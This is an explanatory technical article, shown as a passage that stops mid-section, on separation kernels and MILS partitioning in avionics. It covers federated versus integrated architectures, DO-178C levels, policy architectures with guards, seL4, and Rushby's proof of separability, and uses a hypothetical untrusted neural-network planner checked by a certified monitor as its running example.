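# Separation kernels and MILS partitioning in avionics as a way to isolate untrusted components

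## Why aircraft programs share computers and what must be kept apart

Partitioning divides one aircraft computer among several programs so that a fault or an attack in one cannot reach the rest. Each partition contains a program or a group of programs and has its own fixed memory, processor time and devices. Data passes between partitions only along channels that the system's designers configure in advance. The software that enforces the division can be a separation kernel, a small kernel that makes each partition behave as if it had a computer to itself.

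Aircraft makers need partitioning because they want programs to share computers, which removes the isolation that older aircraft got automatically from separate hardware.

### From one computer per function to shared computers

In a traditional airliner, the autopilot, the autothrottle (which sets engine thrust), the flight management system and the displays each have their own computer system. Engineers call this a federated architecture. The systems exchange little more than sensor readings and control data. Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that a fault in one function has few paths to another because the functions share so little. A fault could still spread through the data they exchange, but designers can make each function check its inputs and tolerate a faulty source.

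Giving every function its own computer takes a lot of hardware, because most functions need several copies to survive hardware failures. Rushby gives typical figures of four or more copies for the primary flight controls and displays, three for the autopilot and automatic landing, two for flight management and one for the autothrottle. A large airliner of the 1990s could carry as many as 50 processors for its major functions, all of which take up space, add weight, draw power and need cooling and maintenance. Even with this many processors, a single failure may ground the aircraft, because a spare processor in one function cannot replace a failed one in another.

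Integrated modular avionics (IMA) puts several functions on shared computers. In *A Survey of Time and Space Partitioning for Space Avionics*, Bredereke lists lower weight, less wiring, lower power consumption, fewer types of spare part to stock and cheaper certification among its advantages. The Airbus A380 and A400M and the Boeing 787 use it. On the A380, up to 30 shared computing modules of eight types host 21 functions from 10 suppliers. One company's program may therefore run on the same processor as another's, and the two companies may know little about each other's programs.

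Rushby argues that even when processors are cheap, the federated design's division of functions makes aircraft less safe. Engine thrust and pitch angle affect each other, yet the autothrottle manages thrust and the autopilot manages pitch, with nothing above them to coordinate the two. Rushby quotes an FAA specialist, A. A. Lambregts, who says that the autothrottle's speed control constantly upsets the autopilot's control of the flight path, and that turbulence makes this worse. Patches for such problems multiplied the modes and submodes that pilots have to understand, and Rushby links the resulting confusion to fatal crashes. This argument supports dividing the functions differently, but only indirectly supports putting them on the same processor. Rushby also thinks that a system of many small, closely coordinated processors would need much the same basic services as IMA.

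Once functions share a processor or a data bus, they lose the natural barrier that separate hardware provided. A faulty program might monopolise the processor, overwrite another program's memory or send commands to another program's actuators. The other programs can do almost nothing to protect themselves, because they depend on the same machine.

Partitioning addresses only the hazards that come from sharing a computer. If a processor fails, every program on it stops, and protecting against that still requires running copies on other processors. But partitioning does have to handle some hardware faults. For example, radiation can flip a bit in the circuit that controls access to memory, and one program may then start writing into another's data, which could not happen if each program had its own computer. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European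 aviation regulator, defines robust partitioning as a means of assuring the intended isolation "in all circumstances", including hardware failures. This mostly agrees with Rushby's account, though it sounds broader.

### Software levels and the cost of sharing

The financial case for partitioning depends on how regulators grade software. The usual guidance is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. The FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of showing compliance but does not make it mandatory. DO-178C ranks programs by software level, from A to E. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a safety assessment of the whole system sets the level before DO-178C is applied, and the level determines how rigorous the development and testing must be.

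Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, meaning it could prevent continued safe flight and landing. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which describes the previous edition, gives fly-by-wire (electronic flight control) as the example. At Level B, a failure is hazardous and might seriously or fatally injure a small number of people on board. Levels C and D cover major and minor failure conditions, and a failure at Level E has no effect on safety. "Assurance" here means documented evidence that the developers have met a list of required objectives. More critical levels have more objectives.

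Suppose one computer runs three programs, at assurance levels A, C and D. Without partitioning, a bug in the Level D program could corrupt the Level A program and undermine its assurance evidence, so all three would have to be assured to Level A. Partitioning keeps a fault in the Level D program from affecting the others, so each program needs only the assurance that its own failure would justify.

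Developers still have to do Level A work, because the safety of the Level A program now depends on the partitioning mechanism. Rushby puts the criticality of that mechanism at no less than that of the most critical function it supports, so in this case the mechanism itself needs Level A assurance. According to Bredereke, developers have to demonstrate the highest level only once, for the platform. This is worthwhile if the mechanism is small compared with the programs it allows to be assured at lower levels, and if many programs reuse it. A large general-purpose operating system is a poor basis for separation, since all the code that the separation relies on needs the highest level of assurance.

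Partitioning within a function improves safety as well as saving money. When every line of code in an autopilot must meet Level A, its developers leave out whatever they can, including useful features such as continuous self-testing or purely informative messages to the pilot. Partitioning lets them add these features at a lower assurance level.

Rushby advises against letting programs share a machine without partitions, even if they are all already at Level A. Some engineers have suggested allowing this on the ground that certification has removed the programs' faults, but it is much easier to show that a program performs its function than to show that it does nothing else. A brief memory error in one program can damage another while the first keeps running normally, so the first program's own tests may never reveal the error. Sharing also creates paths between programs that nobody considered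 when assessing each one alone.

Faults must be contained even when they occur in critical functions, because aircraft certification depends on failures being independent wherever their combination could be catastrophic. A faulty autothrottle, for example, is serious but survivable, provided automatic landing does not fail with it.

### Two standards for a good partition

Because sharing creates the hazard, Rushby's benchmark is a system without sharing. His "Gold Standard" is that a partitioned system should contain faults just as well as an idealised system in which every partition has its own processor and peripherals, and all communication between partitions runs on dedicated lines. Regulators use nearly the same benchmark. EASA considers the main purpose of IMA design and certification to be demonstrating isolation equivalent to that of a federated architecture, and the FAA's draft circular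 *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* has the same aim.

This picture is useful to a kernel designer but less so to a supplier writing a program for one of the partitions, because the idealised system is imaginary and nobody can run tests on it. Rushby credits David Hardin, Dave Greve and Matt Wilding, three engineers at Collins Commercial Avionics, with a formulation that avoids this problem. Their "Alternative Gold Standard" requires that a program's behaviour and performance be "unaffected" by whatever runs in the other partitions.

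The supplier can now use the real machine as its test bench. It loads its program into its own partition, leaves the others empty or fills them with stubs (dummy programs that provide inputs and absorb outputs), and runs its tests. If the standard is met, the program will run exactly the same way when real, possibly faulty software occupies the other partitions.

A partition does not have to resemble a dedicated computer. Bredereke points out that a program on a shared processor runs with "holes" in time, while other partitions run, and that a program controlling real equipment can notice them. The Collins formulation allows these holes as long as nothing the neighbouring partitions do can change them. But the supplier's tests assume that this standard is met and cannot establish it. Running well beside empty partitions does not show how a program would run beside a hostile one, so that evidence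 has to come from the kernel and the hardware.

Read literally, the Alternative Gold Standard forbids communication between partitions, because it requires each partition to be unaffected by the others. Most partitions do communicate. An autopilot that reads airspeed from another partition, for example, is meant to be affected by it. In 1999 Rushby concluded that "unaffected" needs a qualification that allows intended communication and excludes everything else, but he left that as future work. The two standards are nearly equivalent for partitions that never communicate, but the original handles communication better because its dedicated lines already represent the permitted traffic.

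In his later slides, *Partitioning and Protection*, Rushby cites a distinction from the regulators' Certification Authorities Software Team. Component X is strictly protected from component Y if no behaviour of Y affects X's operation, and safely protected if no behaviour of Y affects X's safety properties. An autopilot cannot be strictly protected from its source of airspeed data. It may still be safely protected, but the kernel cannot ensure this alone, because the kernel is designed to deliver the data. Either the autopilot must check what it receives, or the designers must add a guard, a small trusted component that checks what passes through the channel.

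### Separation in space and in time

Comparing a shared machine with a federated one brings out two classes of hazard, and Rushby defines a kind of partitioning for each.

Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another partition's software or private data, in memory or in transit, and from commanding that partition's private devices or actuators.

Temporal partitioning ensures that software in one partition cannot affect the service that another gets from shared resources. "Service" covers the resource's performance and the rate, latency (delay), jitter (variation in the delay) and duration of a partition's scheduled access to it. A program stuck in a loop that never releases the processor violates temporal partitioning even if it leaves other programs' data intact, because their results come too late to fly the aircraft. Guidance on multicore processors, quoted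 by the operating system maker Green Hills Software, uses the corresponding terms "robust resource partitioning" for spatial partitioning and "robust time partitioning" for temporal partitioning.

Rushby's example of a spatial failure is Phobos 1, a Soviet probe that went silent on its way to Mars in 1988. In his account, a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. A buffer is a reserved area of memory, and it overflows when a program writes more data to it than it can hold, so that the excess overwrites adjacent memory. If the two functions had been in separate partitions, the memory hardware would have blocked the write.

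Other accounts of the loss don't mention an overflow. According to NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), a programming error led the ground to send the wrong command on 29 August 1988. Instead of the routine command to switch on a gamma-ray instrument, the ground sent one that turned off the system that kept the spacecraft correctly oriented, so the solar panels faced away from the Sun and the probe lost power. Roald Sagdeev of the Soviet Institute of Space Research blamed a single incorrect letter in a long series of commands, according to a news agency report in The Schenectady Gazette, *Soviet Mistake Led to 'Suicide' for Mars Probe* (1988). Sagdeev was well placed to know, and the ground-command account looks better supported than the overflow account.

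Spatial partitioning stops an overflow, but it doesn't stop a wrong command that arrives through the proper channel at a program designed to carry it out. In this case, only a check on the command's content would have caught the error.

### Trusted and untrusted components

The techniques in use today come from two fields. The separation kernel comes from computer security, where Rushby proposed it in 1981. ARINC 653 comes from safety engineering and is the avionics standard for the interface and services of an operating system that partitions memory and time. Rapita Systems notes that it defines what partitioning provides but not how to assure it. DO-297 was developed in response to that gap. MILS, originally short for Multiple Independent Levels of Security, is an approach to designing a whole system that combines ideas from both fields. It starts with a diagram of components and permitted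 connections, called the policy architecture, and builds the system from separated components and a few trusted ones. One operating system can therefore be a separation kernel, offer the ARINC 653 interface and form the base of a MILS design.

Safety engineers guard against faulty programs and rely on healthy ones to protect themselves, whereas security engineers assume that any program may misbehave and require the separation between partitions to hold regardless. Rushby illustrates the difference with two programs that take turns on a processor and share scratch memory. Each starts afresh on its turn, and its developers have verified that it works whatever the scratch memory contains. A safety engineer can accept this arrangement because leftover data cannot make a healthy program fail. A security engineer who wants the two programs isolated must reject it because the second program could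 read what the first left behind.

MILS takes its vocabulary from computer security. A trusted component is one whose correct behaviour the system's safety or security depends on, so its developers must produce evidence that it behaves correctly. The separation kernel is always trusted in this sense, even if it is badly written and therefore dangerous. An untrusted component may work very well, but the designers assume nothing about it, so the system must stay safe whatever the component does.

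On a hypothetical shared flight computer, a neural network proposes flight paths and certified software decides whether to fly them. The network is untrusted because the usual evidence for the higher software levels does not fit a program produced by training. The certified software and the kernel beneath both programs are trusted.

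## Drawing the components and their permitted connections

Engineers begin a MILS design by drawing a policy architecture, with a box for each component and an arrow for each permitted flow of data. They split and rearrange the boxes until the ones that need trust are few and simple, and only afterward decide which boxes will share a processor.

This approach grew out of a problem with earlier secure computers, whose kernels both allocated the machine's resources and enforced a single security policy on every program. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, argued that such a kernel needs exceptions to its policy, and that these exceptions undermine the case for trusting it.

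### The trusted-process problem

Military computers of the 1970s held files at several classifications. The usual policy for them, multilevel security, had two main rules. A program could not read anything above its own level, and it could not write to anything below that level. The second rule stopped a program that had read a secret file from copying it into an unclassified one. If the kernel enforced these rules everywhere, nobody would need to examine the rest of the software.

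A print spooler, the program that queues files for the printer, has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. Each queued file stays at its owner's level so that the owner can check on the job. The spooler should delete an unclassified file after printing it, but deletion counts as writing to a lower level, which the kernel forbids. Designers got around this by making the spooler a "trusted process", exempt from the rule. KSOS, a secure operating system of the time, had trusted processes for spooling, backups and parts of its network interface.

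With these exemptions, the kernel alone no longer guarantees the policy. Someone must also show that the exempt programs don't abuse their privileges and that no other program can take over those privileges. Rushby complained that the formal models of the day didn't even define what to prove.

The ACCAT Guard, a worse case, passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages going up went straight through, but a human officer had to review every message going down. Its builders based it on KSOS, whose policy allows only upward flow, so the downward traffic depended on trusted processes that existed only to evade the kernel's main rule. Rushby quotes a contemporary remark that verifying these processes "consumed far more resources than originally planned".

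Rushby argued that the rules for a component depend on what it does. For example, a printer server must print the right classification on each job's header page and keep jobs separate, and no system-wide rule covers that. Rushby suggested imagining every function on its own machine, with wires between them. The printer server would then need a wire to the file server and one specific service, deleting files it has printed. An assessor can examine that service much more easily than an exemption from a general rule.

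### The secure network front end

Rushby's main example is a device that sits between a host computer and a network and encrypts what the host sends. Its "red" component receives unencrypted packets from the host. Red passes the data in each packet to an encryption device, the crypto, which passes the encrypted result to the "black" component for transmission. Switches in the network have to read the packet headers, so red sends those to black unencrypted, along a bypass.

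The host's data must never reach the network unencrypted, but a faulty or malicious red component could send it over the bypass in place of headers. Red contains a lot of protocol software, and Rushby considered it too large and complex to verify. The design therefore puts a small guard, the censor, on the bypass to check that the traffic looks like legitimate protocol traffic.

Even if red is malicious, it can send data only along its two outgoing arrows. One leads to the crypto, which encrypts everything, and the other leads to the censor, which blocks anything that doesn't look like a header. Black could broadcast everything it holds, but it holds only encrypted data and checked headers. So neither red nor black needs verifying for security, and either could run an ordinary operating system. The crypto is trusted hardware, so the censor's software is the only software that needs verifying.

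*Separation and Integration in MILS* (Rushby, 2008) compares this with building the same device as one conventional program. Security would then depend on the whole program and on the operating system, network software and runtime library beneath it. Assessors would have to search all of this software for hidden routes to the network.

The censor reduces leakage but doesn't stop it, because red can still encode a little data in headers that look legitimate. Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor could cut the rate to an acceptable level. The count of one verified program also assumes four physically separate boxes. If red, black and the censor share a processor, the separation kernel, the crypto driver and the small runtime library under the censor also become trusted software. That is still far less trusted software than the conventional design requires.

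### What an arrow permits

The front end's security depends on the absence of a direct arrow from red to black. Rushby (2011), in *From DSS to MILS?*, describes the absence of an arrow as "often the key decision" in a policy architecture. If the kernel enforces the drawing, a missing arrow limits a component regardless of the software inside it, so an assessor can rely on the limit without examining that software. For every arrow that leaves an untrusted component, however, someone must consider everything the component might send.

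For this to work, the drawing has to show every permitted flow. In *MILS Architectural Approach Supporting Trustworthiness of the IIoT Solutions*, DeLong and Rudina call this a default-deny policy, under which components exchange no information unless the policy architecture explicitly allows it.

An arrow also limits what the receiving component can read. If the arrow from the censor to black let black read anywhere in the censor's memory, black could read data from red before the censor had checked it. Rushby's 2008 model avoids this by giving each component a region of memory that overlaps no other component's. A channel from P to Q is a small part of P's region, called a port. Q may read its own region and the ports of its incoming channels, but may write only to its own region. Each arrow therefore works in one direction, and two-way communication needs two arrows.

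### The flight computer's diagram

The hypothetical flight computer has four components. Capitals mark the ones that flight safety depends on.

```
                 aircraft state
   CONTROL ------------------------> Planner
    |   ^                               |
    |   |                               | proposals
    |   |    approved proposals         v
    |   +--------------------------- MONITOR
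    |
    |  maintenance data
    v
   Maintenance
```

Control flies the aircraft and is the only component that commands the actuators. It sends the aircraft's state to the Planner, which is the neural network. The Planner sends proposed flight paths to the Monitor, and the Monitor sends the ones it approves to Control. Control also sends data to Maintenance.

No arrow runs from the Planner to Control or to the actuators. At worst, the Planner can send the Monitor dangerous proposals, too many proposals or none at all. The designers can therefore leave the Planner untrusted if the Monitor rejects bad proposals and Control can fly safely when no approved ones arrive. They must verify both conditions separately, because the drawing shows only that they are needed. Maintenance can also be untrusted, because no arrow leaves it.

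The diagram omits the kernel, although everything in it depends on the kernel. *An Application of the MILS Approach To Secure Information Sharing* (DeLong, Hanz and Rushby, 2009) distinguishes operational trusted components, which carry out some visible part of the policy, from foundational ones, which work in the background to protect the others and let them share resources safely. The Monitor and the censor are operational. Foundational components include the separation kernel and a file system that keeps each component's files apart. They have to provide the boxes and arrows in the drawing and no others, whatever the untrusted components do.

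Assessors can examine the two groups separately. The kernel's assessors don't need to know what a safe flight path looks like. The Monitor's assessors can assume that the Planner has no other route to Control and concentrate on whether the checks are right.

Rushby's 2008 account also recommends keeping trusted functions in separate components, because it is easier to make a convincing case for two simple components with one policy each than for one component with two policies. Untrusted functions can share a component, so the Planner's box might contain the network, its libraries and an entire operating system.

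The designers can now allocate hardware. They might run all four components in partitions on one processor or give the Planner its own processor, and the drawing would be the same either way.

### Common drawing errors

The easiest mistake is to overlook a reverse channel. Rushby and Randell (1983), in *A Distributed Secure System*, considered a link that lets a SECRET machine send data to a TOP SECRET one but not receive any. The sender can't deliver data reliably unless the receiver confirms that it is ready and, later, that the data arrived correctly. Each confirmation carries information from TOP SECRET down to SECRET, as would a request for a particular file. The paper's remedy was a trusted file store between the two machines, where the SECRET machine publishes a file and the TOP SECRET machine collects a copy.

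The same mistake is possible with the arrow from Control to the Planner on the flight computer. If Control waits for the Planner to acknowledge each message, the diagram is missing an arrow from the Planner back to Control. The Planner could then stall the software that flies the aircraft by failing to reply.

Control can avoid this by never waiting. It overwrites the port with the latest aircraft state, and the Planner reads the port whenever it runs. Rushby's 2008 paper adds two conditions for this kind of channel. The port's design must prevent the reader from getting part of one message and part of the next, and the messages should contain absolute values. A Planner that misses one altitude reading can use the next, but if the messages contained only changes in altitude, one lost message would make its altitude wrong from then on.

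When data must not be lost, the designers can run the sender and receiver on a fixed schedule, with a fixed amount of data in each period, or they can show the reverse channel in the diagram and put a trusted filter on it.

Another error is to assume that every arrow is a perfect channel. In the front end, an eavesdropper on the channel from red to the censor would defeat the design. The network will see the headers anyway, but red is untrusted and may be sending data in their place. Eavesdropping on the channel from the censor to black does no harm. If a channel is unreliable, the censor needs software to detect and repair errors, and it is no longer small. Rushby suggests moving that software into a separate component next to the censor. Designers should label any imperfect channel, since its faults can change what the trusted components have to do.

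Designers can also put a guard in the wrong place. DeLong and colleagues describe a training system in which aircraft from several countries exchange simulated combat data over four radio subnetworks, each cleared for different information. In the first design, one large training program on each aircraft mixed all the data, and a guard on each outgoing subnetwork removed whatever its members shouldn't see. This doesn't work because the guards have to rely on labels that the untrusted program attached. Worse, a position estimate may combine data from several sensors, and even if the position is blurred, the fact that an aircraft has been detected can reveal what one of those sensors can do.

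The preferred design runs a copy of the training program for each subnetwork and puts the guards upstream, so that each copy receives only data its subnetwork may have. The copies can then stay untrusted. The guards still depend on labels, which now come from the aircraft's main flight software, and DeLong and colleagues accept that this is a partly valid objection to the design. They reply that the flight software is stable and heavily tested, while the training program has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and changes often.

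The flight computer can't use the upstream solution, so the Monitor has to be downstream of the Planner. A guard can keep a secret by withholding it from a program, but the danger from the Planner is a bad proposal, which doesn't exist until the Planner produces it. Part of the lesson still applies, though. The Monitor shouldn't rely on the Planner's own description of a proposal. If the Planner labels a path "clear of terrain", the Monitor has to check the path itself. The Monitor also shouldn't get the aircraft's state from the Planner, so it needs its own sensor inputs or another arrow from Control.

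### Should the kernel enforce the policy?

Some security researchers wanted to keep policy in the kernel. In *Analysis of Three Multilevel Security Architectures*, Levin, Irvine and colleagues (2007) compared MILS with two alternatives and concluded that both were better overall. The "Evaluated Policy" architecture is the older kind of security kernel, with multilevel rules built in. The "Least Privilege" architecture uses a separation kernel with finer controls. In the version they prefer, the kernel allows a program to access a resource only if one table permits the flow between their partitions and another permits that program to use that resource.

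| | Evaluated Policy | MILS | Least Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules are | Built into the kernel | Configuration data | Configuration data |
| What enforces them | Kernel | Kernel and a trusted program | Kernel |
| When assessors can check them | Once, with the kernel | After each configuration change | After each configuration change |
| Memory and processor time | Allocated as needed | Fixed for each partition | Fixed for each partition |

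Levin and colleagues object that a separation kernel enforces whatever configuration it loads at start-up. Evaluating the kernel doesn't show that the configured rules are right, and assessors have to check the rules again whenever they change. Levin and colleagues also object to the trusted program that, in their account of MILS, handles all communication between partitions. It can read and write everywhere, which makes it a single point of failure, and it slows the system down because each message involves three partitions. They credit MILS with simpler protection against covert channels because its resource allocation is fixed. They had no performance measurements, and they accept that a different use could produce a different ranking.

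MILS proponents reply that few systems have only one policy. Randell and Rushby (2007), in *Distributed Secure Systems*, agree that putting policy in the kernel is fine when there is a single policy, but the front end needs strong encryption from one component and careful filtering from another. Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues (2008), in *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing*, point out that multilevel policies are transitive, so if information may flow from red to the censor and from the censor to black, it may also flow directly from red to black. Such a policy therefore can't require that information flow from red to black only through the censor.

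Levin and colleagues partly address this by treating each trusted program's behaviour as part of the policy instead of an exception to it. The kernel can then limit which levels a guard may read and write. But this means giving up the original hope that the kernel's own rules would be enough, and somebody still has to assure the guard.

MILS looks like the better fit for the flight computer because a multilevel policy can't express the rule that the Planner may reach Control only through the Monitor. Not every version of MILS has the single point of failure, either. In Rushby's 2008 account, the kernel provides each channel directly, and no central program has access to all the partitions. Least Privilege's finer controls are compatible with this design and could be worth adding.

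Configuration errors remain a risk, because a single wrong entry could give the Planner a channel to Control, and even a perfect kernel would provide it. Newer tools make such mistakes easier to spot. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) describes Microkit, a toolkit for the seL4 separation kernel. Developers list the components, shared memory and channels in one file, and tools generate the kernel calls that set them up. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) applies Microkit to a drone, where the file gives the untrusted network software no access to the flight control software's memory or threads. An assessor can compare such a file with the drawing, but still needs grounds for trusting the tools that turn it into kernel calls.

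Experience with real systems is mixed. Randell and Rushby recount the 1994 trials of a British office system based on their ideas. At one site, the first attempt failed because of wrong encryption keys, and the second ran into faulty network hardware and was too slow for regular use. A second site's trial failed under heavy network load, and the Treasury then abandoned a third. Randell and Rushby blame the technology and management of the time and point out that similar IMA systems work well. DeLong and colleagues say that MILS-like systems provide the avionics of the F-35 and the second-generation avionics of the F-22. That shows engineers can build such systems, but not how well the systems resist attack.

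### Do component assurances add up?

MILS advocates hope engineers can build an assured system largely from parts that someone else has already assured. Boettcher and colleagues divide the work between suppliers and the integrator, the company that assembles the system. Suppliers show that each operational component enforces its own local policy and that each foundational component keeps its partitions apart. The integrator shows that the local policies, connected as in the drawing, produce the policy the whole system needs. It also shows that the foundational components, as configured, enforce the drawing.

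Rushby's 2008 paper notes that the FAA certifies only whole aircraft, engines and propellers, not their individual components. The most dangerous failures of complex systems come more often from unexpected interactions between parts that each work correctly than from one faulty part. An assessor who examines only the individual parts will miss these interactions.

Rushby argues that separation removes interactions not shown in the diagram, which makes a style of proof called assume-guarantee reasoning possible. Suppose component A guarantees P as long as its surroundings ensure Q, and component B guarantees Q as long as its surroundings ensure P. If A and B are each other's surroundings, then both P and Q hold under suitable conditions, even though the argument looks circular. The most important condition is that the components interact only through the known channels, which a separation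 kernel is meant to ensure.

Secrecy is harder to handle. A standard definition, noninterference, requires roughly that nothing a secret component does affects what an unclassified one can observe. In the slides *Compositional Certification for MILS* (2007), Rushby acknowledges that noninterference doesn't compose, meaning that two components that each satisfy it may violate it when connected. Part of the trouble is that no single run of a program shows whether it leaks, because that depends on what would have happened in other runs. Rushby instead requires a stronger property that assessors can check one run at a time.

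Randell and Rushby admit that they left the proof that the parts of their 1981 design together make a secure system "as an exercise for the reader". Chong and van der Meyden supplied some of that proof in *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014). For each of several example architectures, they found precise constraints on the trusted components. Any system that follows the architecture and whose trusted components meet the constraints has the required information-flow properties, whatever its untrusted components do. This supports the MILS claim for those architectures, but designers of a new one have to find their own constraints and prove that they suffice. In 2011, discussing an earlier version of this work, Rushby still regarded a general formal model of policy architectures as the top research problem.

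Components can also interact through the aircraft itself, and a drawing of the software can't show this. Rushby's 2007 slides briefly mention this kind of interaction, which is how a traditional airliner's autothrottle disturbs its autopilot even though the two run on separate computers. Removing an arrow from the drawing doesn't prevent such interactions, so the integrator's argument needs a model of how the aircraft moves as well as a correct drawing.

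## What a separation kernel does and how separation is proved

If the flight computer runs all four components on one processor, its safety depends on a kernel that allows only the interactions shown in the drawing. Rushby wanted software in a partition to be unable to tell the shared machine from a separate computer. This goal is precise enough that engineers can try to prove that a particular kernel meets it.

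Security engineers wanted proofs because testing had gone badly. Rushby (1981), in *Verification of Secure Systems*, describes the "penetration audits" of the 1960s and 1970s, in which experts with ordinary user access tried to break into a system. Within days they could read any file or take over the machine. Repairing one large system took 10 to 15 person-years and over 250 changes, and a team then broke into the repaired version in less than one person-week. Surviving an audit would show only that a system resisted the attacks the experts tried.

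### The Secure User Environment

Rushby's example of a separation kernel, the Secure User Environment (SUE), was already running in 1981. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment at Malvern, England, built it for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer to support devices like the network front end. The kernel took up about 5K words of memory, including its stack and data.

The SUE could be this small because its designers knew in advance which programs it would run. The kernel and each partition had their own fixed areas of memory. The kernel set the machine's memory management hardware so that a running program could reach only its own area. Nothing moved in or out of memory, so the SUE didn't need the code that general-purpose kernels use for this.

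The kernel did almost no scheduling either. A program kept the processor until it called SWAP, and the kernel then ran the next program in a fixed rotation. A program that never called SWAP would keep all the others from running. Rushby considered this a reliability problem rather than a security problem, because the whole machine served a single function.

On a PDP-11, programs controlled a device by reading and writing registers at ordinary memory addresses, so the hardware that protected memory could also protect devices. Each device belonged permanently to one partition, which contained the software to run it. The hardware still delivered every interrupt (a device's signal that it needs attention) to the SUE kernel, which had to pass it on to the partition that owned the device.

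The SUE's designers banned direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads and writes memory without involving the processor. On the PDP-11, DMA used absolute addresses and bypassed the memory management hardware, so a partition with a DMA device could have used it to overwrite another partition or the kernel. Conventional kernels dealt with this by handling all input and output themselves, which made them much more complicated. The SUE's users relied on special-purpose hardware to recover the speed lost without DMA.

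### What a modern kernel adds

An aircraft can't rely on voluntary switching, because a Planner stuck in a loop would keep Control from running. A modern kernel uses a timer to take the processor away from a program. The timer can go off between any two instructions, so the kernel has to save and restore everything the program was using at that moment. Assessors then have to check the schedule too.

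Flexible scheduling is harder to verify than a fixed rotation. The seL4 kernel's mixed-criticality configuration, MCS, limits how much processor time each task can use. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) gives the example of a network driver that may run for 2 microseconds in every 10. The driver can then interrupt a slow control loop without taking more than 20% of the processor. According to Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops the seL4 proofs, MCS required wide-ranging changes to the kernel. The first proof that the changed kernel meets its specification came only in June 2026.

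DMA has returned because fast devices need it. Many processors now have an IOMMU, which restricts the memory each device can reach. The kernel or another trusted component must set it up correctly, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists address translation for devices among the features that no verified configuration covers.

Some modern kernels also let programs create objects and pass on access rights while the system runs. In seL4, each right is a capability, a token that identifies an object and what its holder may do with it. A program that wants a new thread must supply the memory for it, so no program can use up memory that belongs to the kernel or to another program. But to find the partition boundaries, assessors have to work out which capabilities each program starts with and what it could obtain by using them, whereas they could read the SUE's boundaries from a fixed memory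 map.

Supporting several processor cores adds more code, as does supporting virtual machines, which let a partition run an unmodified copy of Linux. The seL4 project has found defects in its multicore code and in its virtualisation code for Intel processors, neither of which it had verified.

seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, which is small for a kernel with these features. Heiser reports that the effort of verifying a kernel grows with the square of the size of its specification, so doubling the specification takes roughly four times the work. This is a strong reason to keep drivers, file systems and network software in partitions.

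### Proof of separability

A separation kernel must permit some channels and exclude all others. Proving this is harder than proving that no information flows at all, but Rushby showed how to reduce the first problem to the second.

In software, a channel is a shared object X that the sender can write and the receiver can read. To "cut" the channel, the prover replaces X with X1 wherever the sender refers to it and with X2 wherever the receiver does, so the two no longer share an object. The prover cuts every permitted channel and then tries to show that the partitions are completely isolated. If they are, the original kernel had no channels besides the permitted ones.

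The prover would cut the four ports on the flight computer. If the Planner and Control also shared a buffer that the kernel did not clear, the Planner could still affect Control after the cuts, and the proof of isolation would fail.

Rushby admitted that some readers might find the argument specious, because it proves one property of a modified system and infers a different property of the real one. The argument is sound if the two systems differ only in the names of a few objects, so that the prover can understand every consequence of the change.

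To prove isolation, the prover imagines a private machine for each partition. Let s be the complete state of the real machine, including its memory, registers and devices. For each partition c, the prover defines a function Φc that picks out of s the state of c's private machine. When the real machine performs an operation op, two conditions must hold:

```
If c is the active partition:    Φc(op(s)) = opc(Φc(s))
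If c is an inactive partition:   Φc(op(s)) = Φc(s)
```

Here opc is an operation on c's private machine. The state visible to the active partition must change exactly as it would on that partition's own machine, and the state visible to inactive partitions must not change.

Devices can change the machine's state too, and interrupts can change which instruction runs next. Rushby therefore added four conditions:

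- When one of a partition's own devices provides input, the effect on its private machine depends only on that input and the private machine's previous state.
- Input from other partitions' devices has no effect on the private machine.
- The output of a partition's devices depends only on the state of its private machine.
- The next operation that the real machine performs for a partition depends only on the state of its private machine.

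Rushby called the method "proof of separability". None of the six conditions limits how long a partition waits for its turn. The SUE could satisfy all of them even though any program could keep the processor forever, so an aircraft kernel needs separate evidence about timing.

### A machine with one register

Rushby demonstrated the method on a toy kernel with eight general registers. A single register R is enough to show how it works.

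Suppose two partitions, RED and BLACK, take turns using a register, R. Each has a save area in memory that holds its value of R while the other runs. A partition's private machine has just one register, whose value is read from R when the partition is active and from its save area when it isn't.

RED can add 1 to R or call SWAP. A correct SWAP copies R into RED's save area, loads R from BLACK's save area and makes BLACK active. On RED's private machine, SWAP should do nothing, since RED should find its register unchanged when it next runs.

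Each of the three SWAP rows below starts from the state after RED has added 1.

| Step | Active | R | RED's save area | BLACK's save area | RED's private register | BLACK's private register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | RED | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| RED adds 1 | RED | 6 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Correct SWAP | BLACK | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| SWAP that doesn't save R | BLACK | 9 | 0 | 9 | **0** | 9 |
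| SWAP that doesn't reload R | BLACK | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 | **6** |

The addition satisfies both conditions because RED's private register goes from 5 to 6, as it would on a machine of its own, and BLACK's stays at 9. The correct SWAP changes neither private register, even though it changes R and a save area.

If SWAP doesn't save R, RED's private register goes from 6 to 0. RED was active when it called SWAP, so this breaks the condition for the active partition. A proof has to cover every value of R, but a test could easily miss this bug, because if R had contained 0 when RED called SWAP, the old value in the save area would have been correct by luck.

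If SWAP saves R but doesn't reload it, BLACK's private register changes from 9 to 6. BLACK was inactive, so its register should not have changed. The change also leaks RED's data to BLACK, since 6 is RED's value.

A prover could not hide the leak by leaving R out of BLACK's private machine. As soon as BLACK sends the contents of R to one of its devices, the output depends on something outside that machine, which breaks the condition on outputs.

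### Why information-flow analysis rejects SWAP

The standard technique in 1981 was information-flow analysis. The analyst gives every variable a security label, or colour, and checks that each operation moves information only between variables whose colours permit it. If a partition called RED is isolated from another, the operations it calls may access only RED variables.

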